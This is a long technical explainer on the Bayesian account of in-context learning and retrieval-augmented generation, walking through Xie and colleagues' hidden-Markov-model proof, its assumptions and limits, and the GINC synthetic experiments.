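# In-context learning and retrieval-augmented generation as implicit Bayesian inference over latent concepts

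## Prompts, retrieved passages and Bayes' rule

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well how each document continues. The weights usually stay fixed after that, but people can still get the model to do a new task by changing only its prompt, which is known as in-context learning. The prompt may include a few solved examples, or relevant passages that a search system fetches. Researchers call the use of fetched passages retrieval-augmented generation.

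One explanation of why this works treats the prompt as evidence about a hidden concept, roughly the kind of document the prompt belongs to. The model's prediction is then a weighted average over the concepts that remain plausible, with the weights given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), credits the first account of this kind to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*.

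### Demonstrations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model of the GPT type breaks the probability of a whole text into a chain of predictions, each of one token given everything before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training raises the probability the model assigns to the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program picks a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. The tokens already in place are the context.

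In-context learning became widely known through GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by giving it worked input-output pairs, called demonstrations, followed by an unsolved case. They drew the demonstrations at random from the task's training set and separated them with one or two line breaks. "Few-shot" prompts held as many demonstrations as would fit into a context of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. "One-shot" prompts held one, and "zero-shot" prompts held only an instruction.

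On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot. An 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned for question answering scored 37.4%. GPT-3 gained much less on TriviaQA, another question set, where it scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% in the same three settings. Brown and colleagues suggested that demonstrations helped more on WebQuestions because its questions, or the style of their answers, were unusual for GPT-3.

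On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, but rose to 86.4% with many. Nothing in the passage itself indicates that exactly one word should follow, so a plain language model also assigns probability to longer continuations. Many fill-in-the-blank examples make the one-word format clear, but a single example may not. The zero-shot prompt also had a different format, so the drop is not purely the effect of adding one demonstration. Models have long since passed these scores, but a theory still has to explain why demonstrations help by very different amounts and why one can be worse than none.

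### Retrieved passages

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model information that its training did not include, such as later events or a company's private files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the procedure has developed.

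Before any question arrives, software splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. The user's question, sometimes rewritten, becomes a query, and a retriever scores passages against it. Some retrievers count shared words, as the BM25 method does, while others compare numerical representations that a neural network computes for the query and the passage. The best-scoring passages go into the context with the question, and the model generates its answer token by token as usual. The answer it would give without the passages is called its closed-book answer. In older systems the designer fixes the order of these steps, but in the agentic systems that Tang and colleagues cover, the model's output determines at run time whether to search, what to search for, and how often.

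A passage and a question can be joined very crudely. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) took the idea from in-context learning and placed one retrieved passage in front of the text, leaving the model unchanged. The paper measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word. On Wikipedia text, retrieval with BM25 cut the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 model from 37.5 to 29.6. Across the GPT-2 models and five collections of text, retrieval improved perplexity as much as using a model two to three times larger.

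In next-token prediction, demonstrations and retrieved passages are both earlier tokens that change the probabilities of later ones. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) extends the term "in-context learning" to any distribution of sequences in which context non-trivially improves later predictions. A single explanation may not cover both cases, since a passage often states the answer directly and a demonstration rarely does.

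### Why it is puzzling

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token of documents, not to learn from demonstrations. Earlier "meta-learning" methods had deliberately trained models to pick up a task from a set of examples, as a Stanford AI Lab post on the Bayesian account notes.

Prompts also look unlike those documents. The usual example in this literature, from Xie and colleagues, is a prompt made up of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", in that order. GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". A biography normally moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but this prompt moves from a nationality to another person's name, and "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German" in ordinary text.

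Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. They thought the answer varied by task, and that the model probably learns to unscramble words from the prompt but must have learned to translate in training. On the Bayesian account, which is close to the recognition view, demonstrations mostly indicate which of the model's existing abilities the task requires.

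### The hidden concept

Models that explain documents with hidden variables are older than large language models. In the topic model from *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003), every document is a mixture of topics, and a topic is a probability distribution over words. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) fitted such a model to Wikipedia articles in *Deep de Finetti*. One topic had "storm", "hurricane" and "winds" among its top words, and another had "song", "album" and "band". To generate a document, the model draws a mixture (say 70% weather and 30% history), and then for each word draws a topic from the mixture and a word from that topic. A reader sees only the words but can use them to infer the mixture. A page full of "storm" and "winds" probably has a lot of weather in its mixture, so "hurricane" is a reasonable guess for the next word.

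A concept in the later work is a broader variable of the same sort. It fixes the statistics of a whole document, including its subject, its format and the relations between its parts. Topic models ignore word order, so Xie and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, which produces sequences. At each step, the model moves to an unseen state that depends only on the previous one, and that state emits a token. For biographies, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", with the nationality state emitting "German" or "Indian". The concept sets the probabilities of moving from state to state. To produce a training document, one draws a concept and runs its hidden Markov model.

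Three quantities describe what a context reveals about the concept. The prior, p(concept), is the concept's probability before any text has appeared. The likelihood, p(context | concept), is the probability that this concept would produce this text. The posterior, p(concept | context), is the concept's probability once the text is known, and Bayes' rule gives it:

p(concept | context) = p(context | concept) × p(concept) / p(context)

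The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all concepts, which makes the posteriors add up to one. To predict what comes next, one takes each concept's prediction and averages them, weighted by the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

p(output | context) = Σ p(output | concept, context) × p(concept | context), summed over concepts

The context appears twice on the right-hand side. It shifts weight between concepts, and it also enters each concept's own prediction. For example, "Marie Curie was" matters even after the concept is certain, because it names the person. A retrieved passage that states the answer could affect the output mainly through each concept's prediction, with little change in the posterior.

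### The nationality example in numbers

Suppose there are only two concepts. Under "name then nationality", which has a prior probability of 0.1, people's names are followed by their nationalities. Under "name then occupation", which has a prior probability of 0.9, they are followed by their jobs. A demonstration such as "Albert Einstein was German" can occur under either concept, but assume each demonstration is ten times as probable under the first, so its likelihood ratio is ten. Assume also that the words "Marie Curie was" are equally probable under both concepts, and that the probability of "Polish" coming next is 0.6 under the first and 0.02 under the second.

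The calculation is easiest in odds. The nationality concept starts at 1 to 9, and each demonstration multiplies its odds by ten, giving 10 to 9, then 100 to 9, then 1,000 to 9.

| Demonstrations | Posterior of "name then nationality" | Posterior of "name then occupation" | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

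The last entry, for instance, is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.02. Most of the increase comes early, and the probability of "Polish" can never rise above 0.6, however many demonstrations follow, because an average of the concepts' predictions cannot exceed the highest of them. How quickly the probability rises depends heavily on the likelihood ratio. If the demonstrations were only twice as probable under the nationality concept, its posterior after three of them would be 0.47.

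Real demonstrations do not all carry the same weight of evidence, so the theory works with an average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average of the log likelihood ratio over samples from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P is the distribution of demonstrations under the right concept, and Q is their distribution under a rival. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. In the example, the ratio of P to Q is always ten, so the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 in natural logarithms. When demonstrations are drawn independently from P, the log odds in favour of the right concept grow by about this amount with each one, so the odds grow exponentially.

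The calculation so far leaves out the transitions between demonstrations. A jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable under both concepts. If it is equally improbable under both, it cancels, but if it is more probable under the wrong concept, it counts against the right one. If each transition were three times as probable under "name then occupation", the net ratio per demonstration would fall from 10 to about 3.3. If each were twenty times as probable, every further demonstration would shift the posterior toward the wrong concept. Xie and colleagues proved, for mixtures of hidden Markov models, that the most probable answer is still correct in the limit of many demonstrations if the evidence within each demonstration is larger than the error from such mismatches.

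### What "implicit" means

GPT-3's developers did not write Bayes' rule into it, and the account does not require GPT-3 to compute the rule at any step. A program that only counts documents can produce the same output. Suppose it has a vast library of documents generated by the two concepts above. Given two demonstrations and "Marie Curie was", it finds every document that opens with exactly that text. If there are 109, with 100 from the nationality concept and 9 from the occupation concept, they match the odds of 100 to 9. "Polish" comes next in about 60 of the 109, so the program reports 60/109, or 0.55. This is the posterior predictive probability in the table, although the program uses no prior, likelihood or representation of concepts.

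Training pushes a neural network towards the same probabilities that a table of counts would give. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, and its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies. If a mixture of concepts produced the documents, those frequencies are the posterior predictive distribution. Xie and colleagues assume that the model fits this distribution exactly. *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti* (2024) considers exchangeable sequences, whose probability does not depend on the order of their items, and similarly argues that predicting only the observable items can still amount to reasoning about the hidden variable behind them.

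A network might also represent something like a posterior internally. Zhang and colleagues looked for one by training small transformers on artificial documents with five topics, then fitting a linear classifier to the networks' internal activity. In the easiest setting, the classifier identified a document's main topic 83% of the time, against 87% for a topic model fitted to the same data. They also recovered topic mixtures from GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, which were trained on natural text. These results are decent evidence that the networks encode topic information, but weaker evidence about how they predict, since a classifier can find information that a network never uses. A plain table of word representations, trained directly to predict topics, also did slightly better than the transformer.

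A model can also give the same answer as a Bayesian predictor without assigning the same probabilities. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports Gabriel Poesia's objection that although a Bayesian predictor makes the fewest possible errors, a model that makes equally few need not behave like one. In the example, after two or three demonstrations, a model that had jumped to 0.95 for "Polish" after the first would name the same country as the Bayesian predictor, so counting right answers could not distinguish them.

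The argument from training also has a gap when applied to in-context learning. For most real prompts, the counting program would find no matching document, because hardly anyone writes pages of unrelated examples joined by line breaks. A low penalty on ordinary documents does little to constrain a network's output after such a prompt, so its predictions there depend on how it generalises from the documents it did see.

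## The 2021 proof that a mixture of hidden Markov models learns from its prompt

Xie and colleagues set this gap aside by assuming that the model's predictions fit the mixture exactly after any text, including prompts unlike anything in the training data. They can then ignore the neural network and use probability theory alone to work out what the mixture of hidden Markov models that generates the documents would predict after a string of demonstrations it would almost never generate.

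### Documents and prompts

In symbols, each document of T tokens has a concept θ, drawn from a family of concepts Θ according to the prior p(θ). The concept fixes the transition matrix, the table of probabilities for moving between hidden states. The probability of a document is an average over concepts:

p(o₁, …, o_T) = ∫ p(o₁, …, o_T | θ) p(θ) dθ

With a finite list of concepts, the integral is a sum.

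Prompts come from a different process, the prompt distribution. All demonstrations in a prompt share one concept, the prompt concept θ∗. To produce a demonstration, the process draws a starting hidden state from a separate start distribution and follows the transitions of θ∗ for k tokens. The first k − 1 tokens are the input and the last is the output. If "Einstein", "was" and "German" count as one token each, k is 3 and the output is "German". A delimiter, typically a line break, ends each demonstration, and the process draws a new starting state for the next one. After n demonstrations, the prompt ends with a test input of k − 1 tokens, without its output.

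The task depends partly on the starting state. For example, when a biography concept runs from name to nationality to occupation, the task is to predict nationality if the demonstrations start with a name, and occupation if they start with a nationality.

The predictor in the proof picks the most probable next token under the pretraining distribution, given a prompt drawn from the prompt distribution. Its 0-1 error is the probability that this token differs from the true output. Because outputs are drawn at random, the lowest possible error is usually above zero, even for someone who knows θ∗.

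Within a demonstration, every transition after the first state follows θ∗, as in a pretraining document. The prompt and pretraining distributions differ at the joins between demonstrations. After each line break, the prompt starts afresh instead of continuing from the previous line, often in a state where a new line of a real document would rarely begin. Each demonstration therefore supplies k tokens of good evidence and one mismatched join, and the proof compares the two.

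### Why the standard theorem does not apply

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is a general result in statistics about how a posterior behaves as data accumulate. Under regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the data most probable. Its spread shrinks, and the prior's influence vanishes.

The usual version requires independent observations drawn from one of the models the posterior ranges over. A prompt meets neither requirement. Its demonstrations are independent under the prompt distribution, but under the pretraining distribution the prompt is one continuous document, in which each hidden state depends on the one before. The prompt also isn't drawn from any concept in Θ, including θ∗, because none of them generates text that starts afresh after each line break.

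Extensions of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem existed in 2021, but none covered this case. Xie and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Gunst and Shcherbakova that covers hidden Markov models, but only when the observations come from the model itself. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, allow the data to come from outside the model family. They show that the posterior is still approximately normal, but that a range containing 95% of the posterior, for example, need not contain the true value 95% of the time. Xie and colleagues prove a more modest result from scratch. They do not describe the posterior's shape, and they need only the most probable answer to be correct.

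### The five assumptions

Assumption 1 gives the proof places to divide the prompt into separate demonstrations. Certain hidden states emit only the delimiter, a line break, and no other states emit it. When a delimiter appears, the chain must therefore be in one of these states, though we don't know which. This is nearly enough to separate a demonstration from everything before it, because the past in a hidden Markov model affects the future only through the current state. If other states could also emit the delimiter, the state at that point could be almost any state, and the demonstrations would remain dependent on each other.

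Later theories have kept some version of this device. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) directly assume that, under any one concept, the text before a line break and the text after it are approximately independent. They justify this by arguing that consecutive paragraphs do not depend heavily on each other. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on a special space of delimiter tasks, matched one to one with delimiter tokens.

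Assumption 2 keeps the delimiter from becoming strong evidence for the wrong concept. The probability of moving from any state to a given delimiter state is above a constant c₁ under θ∗ and below c₂ under every other concept. The probability that a document starts in a given delimiter state lies between c₃ and c₄. If line breaks were instead ten times as common in poems as in biographies, every delimiter in a prompt of biographical facts would multiply the odds of "poem" by ten, and each added demonstration would add another delimiter.

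Even if the posterior settles on θ∗, the answer can be wrong. If new lines in biographies nearly always open with an occupation, the mixture may treat an ambiguous test input as an occupation when it should be a name. Assumption 3 limits this error by requiring the prompt's start distribution to be close to the distribution of states after a delimiter under θ∗. The total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, must be less than Δ/4, where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best answers. If "Polish" has probability 0.6 and the runner-up 0.2, Δ is 0.4 and the distance must be below 0.1. According to the proof, each answer's probability then changes by less than 0.2, so "Polish" remains the most probable answer.

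This tolerance is too generous because the appendix leaves out a division by the probability of the test input. When a test input is rare, a small difference in the start distribution can produce a large difference in the answers, so the permitted distance should shrink in proportion to the input's probability. The error is easy to fix, but the fix makes the assumption considerably stronger for long or unusual inputs.

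Assumption 4 is that θ∗ belongs to Θ, which statisticians call well-specification. Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the concepts that the prior includes. If the demonstrations follow a concept outside Θ, the posterior can only favor other concepts, and the resulting predictions may be wrong however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

Assumption 5 is a set of regularity conditions, most of which rule out zero probabilities. Under θ∗, every transition has a probability above c₅, every state starts a document with probability at least c₈, and some state emits each token with a probability above c₆. The prior covers the whole family of concepts, and its density is bounded. Without such conditions, one impossible join between demonstrations could permanently eliminate the right concept. For example, if no biography could continue from "German" and a line break to a person's name,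 the second demonstration would give the biography concept a posterior of zero. Wies and colleagues impose a similar minimum on the probability of every token in every context, and consider in-context learning impossible without it.

The last step of the proof divides by p(θ∗), so the right concept also needs a positive prior probability. If the list of concepts is finite, a prior that covers the family gives each concept a positive probability. If the concepts form a continuum, any single one can have probability zero, as a single exact height does among people, and the proof of Theorem 1 does not work as written. Wies and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a minimum prior probability for each concept.

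### The proof

Write Sₙ for the n demonstrations with their delimiters, and x for the test input. The posterior predictive distribution weights each concept's answer by p(Sₙ, x | θ) × p(θ), up to a constant. Xie and colleagues divide all these weights by p(Sₙ, x | θ∗), the probability of the prompt under the right concept. The divisor is the same for every answer, so the ranking of answers does not change. Each concept's weight is now its prior multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which they write as exp(n × rₙ(θ)), with

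rₙ(θ) = (1/n) × log [ p(Sₙ, x | θ) / p(Sₙ, x | θ∗) ]

Here rₙ is the average log likelihood ratio per demonstration. For θ∗ it is zero, so the factor is always 1. If rₙ settles at −0.1 for a rival concept, its factor is about 0.37 after 10 demonstrations and 0.007 after 50, and it keeps falling towards zero. The theorem follows if rₙ tends to a negative number for every rival.

The difficulty is that p(Sₙ, x | θ) does not split into one factor per demonstration, because the hidden state carries information across each join. Here the delimiters come in. The text before demonstration Oᵢ affects its probability only through the delimiter state just before it:

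p(Oᵢ | earlier text, θ) = Σ p(Oᵢ | h, θ) × p(h | earlier text, θ), summed over delimiter states h

Assumption 2 bounds the last factor from above for a rival and from below for θ∗. Replacing it by these bounds raises the likelihood ratio by a factor of at most c₂/c₁. What remains is the probability of a demonstration that follows a delimiter state. The proof exchanges this for p(Oᵢ | θ), the probability of the same tokens at the start of a fresh document, which costs at most a further (c₂/c₁) × (c₄/c₃). Each demonstration therefore satisfies

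p(Oᵢ | earlier text, θ) / p(Oᵢ | earlier text, θ∗) ≤ (c₂/c₁)² × (c₄/c₃) × p(Oᵢ | θ) / p(Oᵢ | θ∗)

The logarithm of the constant factor is the delimiter error, ε_delim = 2 log(c₂/c₁) + log(c₄/c₃), which does not depend on the demonstration's length or its place in the prompt. Each demonstration contributes one such error, and rₙ is an average over demonstrations, so these errors add ε_delim to the bound on rₙ. The test input adds a fixed constant, which is divided by n and so goes to zero as n grows.

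The exchange for a fresh document has a small gap. It uses Bayes' rule to reverse the direction of time, so it needs a bound on the probability that a state came from a delimiter state. Assumption 2 bounds only the probability of moving into a delimiter state. Assuming the reversed bounds as well would close the gap without changing the form of the result.

The terms log [p(Oᵢ | θ) / p(Oᵢ | θ∗)] are independent under the prompt distribution, so by the law of large numbers their average tends to its expected value. That value is a difference between two KL divergences:

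KL(p_prompt ‖ p(· | θ∗)) − KL(p_prompt ‖ p(· | θ))

The left-hand divergence measures how far real demonstrations are from text that θ∗ would produce at the start of a document. The two differ only in the distribution of their starting state. Since θ∗ gives every starting state a probability of at least c₈, no demonstration is more than 1/c₈ times as probable in a prompt as at the start of such a document. The divergence is therefore at most log(1/c₈), which Xie and colleagues call ε_start.

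The right-hand divergence is the evidence against the rival. It breaks into k terms, one for each token. KLⱼ(θ∗ ‖ θ) is the divergence between the prompt's distribution for token j and the rival's, given the tokens before it and averaged over demonstrations. Putting the pieces together gives

lim rₙ(θ) < ε_start + ε_delim − Σ KLⱼ(θ∗ ‖ θ), summed over j = 1, …, k

The bound is negative if the evidence in one demonstration is larger than the error terms. This is the distinguishability condition, which has to hold for every concept θ other than θ∗:

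Σ KLⱼ(θ∗ ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

Under the five assumptions and this condition, the most probable answer under the pretraining distribution comes to match the most probable answer under the prompt distribution as n goes to infinity (Theorem 1). The 0-1 error therefore falls to the lowest achievable value. The factors of all the other concepts vanish in the limit, and Assumption 3 ensures that the remaining concept gives the right answer.

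The sum runs over all k tokens, only one of which is the output, so the other tokens can also help identify the concept. For example, a person's name followed by "was" makes a biography more likely than a recipe before any nationality appears. Lengthening the demonstrations adds terms to the left-hand side without changing the error terms, so under this theory longer inputs should help even when they reveal nothing more about how inputs map to outputs.

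### The condition in numbers

Suppose c₈ is 0.2, c₂/c₁ is 1.2 and c₄/c₃ is 1.5. Evidence is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, measured in nats, so one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The start error is log 5, or 1.61 nats, and the delimiter error is 2 log 1.2 + log 1.5, or 0.77 nats, for a total of 2.38 nats. Suppose also that each token carries an average of 0.3 nats of evidence against the closest rival.

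| Demonstration length k | Evidence (nats) | Error terms (nats) | Evidence minus errors | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.38 | −0.88 | fails |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.38 | 0.02 | barely holds |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.38 | 0.62 | holds |

At k = 8, a prompt would need about 225 average demonstrations for the bound on the rival concept's likelihood to fall to one hundredth of the right concept's, compared with eight at k = 10. The theorem applies equally to both cases because they reach the same limit.

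A value of 0.2 for c₈ is very favourable. The starting probabilities sum to one, so c₈ cannot exceed one divided by the number of hidden states, and 0.2 allows at most five states. With 100 states, the start error is at least 4.6 nats, and the demonstrations in the example would need 18 tokens instead of 8. This minimum error grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but a model of real language would need very many states.

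Distinguishability is a sufficient but not necessary condition. When it fails, the upper bound on rₙ is zero or positive, but rₙ itself may still be negative. The error terms in the bound are worst cases. If prompts start in the same states as documents, with the same frequencies, the true start error is zero, but the bound still includes 1.61 nats for it. Without that term, only the 0.77 nats for delimiters would remain, and five-token demonstrations, with 1.5 nats of evidence, would be long enough.

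The nationality example from the previous section also shows that the condition is stricter than necessary. Each demonstration there was ten times as probable under the right concept, a difference of 2.30 nats, which is slightly less than the 2.38 needed here. Yet with joins that favour neither concept, three demonstrations raised the right concept's posterior to 0.99. The model can also give the right answer without identifying the concept, if the remaining rivals favour the same output.

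If a prompt fails the condition, that is therefore weak evidence that it will not work. The condition is more useful for predicting which changes improve in-context learning. Other things being equal, longer demonstrations, less distracting delimiters and more distinct concepts should all help.

### Concepts too close to tell apart

Distinguishability has to hold even for the closest rival, and this conflicts with well-specification. A broader family Θ is more likely to contain the concept behind a given prompt, but it also contains more near-copies of that concept. If concepts vary continuously, as when a transition probability can take any value, some rivals are so similar to θ∗ that their KL terms are almost zero. The condition then fails whenever the error terms are positive.

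With such rivals present, the joins can consistently favour a near-copy of θ∗, and the posterior may settle on the wrong concept. More demonstrations do not correct the mistake, because they add joins in the same proportion. Theorems 2 and 3 limit the resulting error. A rival that fails the condition has a total divergence from the prompt of at most ε_start + ε_delim over a demonstration. It must therefore make similar predictions at most positions, so confusing it with θ∗ should add little error.

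However, only the last token counts in the task. Two concepts could agree on every input token and differ only in whether a nationality or an occupation comes last. Their total divergence might be too small to meet the condition, even though all of it fell on the answer. In that case, averaging over a long demonstration would give no assurance about the answer.

Theorem 2 excludes this possibility by assuming enough smoothness that, near θ∗, each KL term is approximately quadratic in the distance between the concepts' parameters. The curvature of that quadratic is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in the concept alters the distribution of a token. If the total divergence over a long demonstration is small, the rival's parameters must be close to θ∗, and so its answers must be close too. The bound includes γ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest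 across all positions and directions. When γ is large, the bound is weak, because some small change to the concept could barely affect the inputs and still change the answer sharply. If some change had no effect on one of the tokens, the smallest curvature would be zero and the bound would guarantee nothing.

Theorem 3 does not assume smoothness, but it makes the length of the test example random, uniform between 2 and k. The error is therefore an average over positions 2 to k, and the total divergence is divided among them. Demonstrations still all have length k, an inconsistency that Xie and colleagues leave to future work.

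In the limit of many demonstrations, both theorems have the form

excess 0-1 error ≤ g⁻¹( C × (ε_start + ε_delim) / (k − 1) )

where the error terms take their largest value among the rivals that fail the condition. The constant C is 1 in the proof of Theorem 3 and depends on γ in Theorem 2. The function g converts an error rate δ into a KL divergence:

g(δ) = ½ [ (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) + (1 + δ) log(1 + δ) ]

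Both results also assume that the same predictor minimises the 0-1 error and the logarithmic penalty used in training.

Xie and colleagues describe the excess error as falling roughly as 1/k, on the grounds that g⁻¹ is roughly linear for divergences up to 0.7. That holds for the KL bound but is optimistic for the error. For small δ, g(δ) is close to δ²/2, so g⁻¹ behaves like a square root, and the bound on the error falls more like 1/√k. With error terms of 2.38 nats, Theorem 3 gives these values:

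| Demonstration length k | Bound on KL divergence (nats) | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.0024 | 0.07 |

A bound of 0.69 on an error rate is almost useless, and demonstrations in practice are often short, so the theorems establish a trend more than a usable guarantee. According to a Stanford AI Lab post on the work, adding demonstrations brings the error closer to its limit, while lengthening them lowers the limit.

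### How far the theorem reaches

In the philosophical discussion *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, Wu (2026) describes the result as a finding about an ideal predictor under specified assumptions and denies that it is a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. This is a fair reading, though the idealized setting differs from natural-language prompting more in some respects than in others.

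Theorem 1 gives no rate in n, the number of demonstrations, which is mostly a technical limitation. The theorem holds as n goes to infinity, while a real prompt may contain five demonstrations. The prior has no effect in the limit but matters a great deal when n is small. If the right concept starts at odds of one to a million against a rival, it needs 13.8 nats of evidence to reach even odds. That takes about 22 demonstrations at a net gain of 0.62 nats each, and nearly 700 at 0.02 nats each. Wies and colleagues later proved guarantees for finite numbers of demonstrations.

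The assumption of exact fit is harder to relax. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into a "Bayes gap", which is its excess error over the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty about the task that remains after the context. Xie and colleagues assume the Bayes gap is zero and study the remaining uncertainty. This assumption may be tolerable for ordinary documents, but not for prompts that no training document resembles, for the reason given at the end of the previous section.

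*A Research Question*, an online research note, asks in general how a model that matches Bayesian inference on its pretraining mixture will behave when a prompt comes from outside that mixture. Wies and colleagues allow imperfect pretraining, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because they still assume the model's error is small after every possible context, including those that never occur in training.

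Because the proof assumes that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, it does not depend on attention, the number of layers or the training procedure, and it would apply equally to a giant lookup table. The theorem therefore cannot explain why one network learns better from prompts than another with the same training data. The Stanford AI Lab post acknowledges that the framework describes only the effect of the pretraining data, and lists scale, architecture and training objective as open questions.

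Assumption 4 excludes concepts absent from pretraining, and the models trained in the paper's synthetic experiments failed on them. GPT-3 sometimes did better. The Stanford AI Lab post describes an artificial task, devised by Frieda Rong, in which the model has to label sports as animals, vegetables as sports, and so on. GPT-3 learned it almost perfectly, although such a mapping is unlikely to have appeared in its training text. The Bayesian account could explain this if a concept were a combination of parts, such as a syntax and a set of meanings, because a model that knew each part could then recognise a new pairing. The proof does not cover this case, because it defines Θ as a fixed set of whole concepts.

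That objection is central to Hahn and Goyal's *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023). They replace the fixed set with an open-ended space of tasks that recombine operations found in the training text, but keep the idea that a good predictor implicitly identifies the process that generated the prompt.

Hahn and Goyal also point out an assumption about natural text. The theorems concern recovering a hidden Markov model from one sequence. Applying them to a task such as naming nationalities requires documents in which a single concept produces similar text about one person after another. Xie and colleagues' model has this property because the hidden state can move from person to person while the concept stays the same. This in effect assumes that biographies of different people tend to appear next to each other in the training data. Lists, tables and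 encyclopedia indexes are like this, but an ordinary Wikipedia biography stays mostly with one person. If such repetitive text were rare, a concept could match each demonstration well and still give a very low probability to a second person following the first. The proof would then have to account for that low probability at every join between demonstrations.

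## The GINC experiments: which predictions held in a synthetic language

The proof assumes a model that fits its training documents exactly, so it doesn't establish what a trained network would do. To find out, Xie and colleagues built GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset), a small artificial language whose documents come from a known mixture of hidden Markov models. They trained small networks on the documents and tested them on prompts.

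### How GINC works

Each hidden state in GINC combines an entity, such as Einstein, with a property, such as nationality. Ten entities and ten properties make 100 states, and a fixed table assigns one token to each. One property always produces the delimiter, a backslash. The other 90 cells hold tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150. With a vocabulary of 50, many tokens appear in several cells, so a single token often does not reveal the state.

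The entity stays the same from one token to the next with a probability of at least 0.9, whatever the concept. The property changes much faster, and each concept is a table of the property's transition probabilities. GINC has five concepts, all equally probable. Each of its 1,000 training documents follows one concept and is 10,240 tokens long, for a total of about 10 million tokens.

Each prompt has one concept and one starting property. Every demonstration begins with that property and a random entity, follows the concept for k tokens, and ends with a backslash. Xie and colleagues tested k = 3, 5, 8 and 10 with between 0 and 64 demonstrations, using 2,500 prompts for each combination. They counted a prediction as correct if it was the most probable final token under the prompt's concept, so 100% accuracy is possible. The fixed starting property may violate Assumption 3, which requires demonstrations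 to start in the states that normally follow a delimiter. They kept it because it was simple and worked in practice.

### More and longer demonstrations

As the theory predicts, accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, both in transformers and in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, seeing this in both architectures suggests that the main effect comes from the structure of the training data.

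Changing the training data gave stronger evidence. When a four-layer transformer was trained on documents from only one concept, extra demonstrations made no difference, as the theory predicts, because there were no other concepts to rule out. In-context learning also failed when the training data had random transitions, which exposed the model to every pair of successive tokens but gave it no concept to infer. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports the same failure in an experiment with GPT-2. Removing the extra persistence of entities had much less effect, although accuracy fell somewhat with the 50-token vocabulary. In-context learning in GINC therefore depends most on the concept persisting through a document.

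The four-layer transformer also failed on prompts from five concepts absent from its training data. The theory is consistent with this failure but does not predict it, because the theorem covers only concepts in the prior.

The effect of length is harder to interpret, because k sets the length of the test input as well as that of the demonstrations. A longer test input gives more information about the current hidden state, even if the concept is already known. Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023), in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, tested a variant of the hidden Markov model in which each state always emits the same token, as in GINC itself. The version with 50 states per token had these accuracies:

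| Length k | No demonstrations | 1 demonstration | 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.4% | 44.5% | 46.8% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 89.9% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.8% |

At length 10, the nine tokens of the test input were almost enough on their own, so demonstrations add very little for a model this well suited to GINC. The improvement that Xie and colleagues saw with more demonstrations may therefore partly reflect how poorly their networks used short contexts. This model also failed on unseen concepts.

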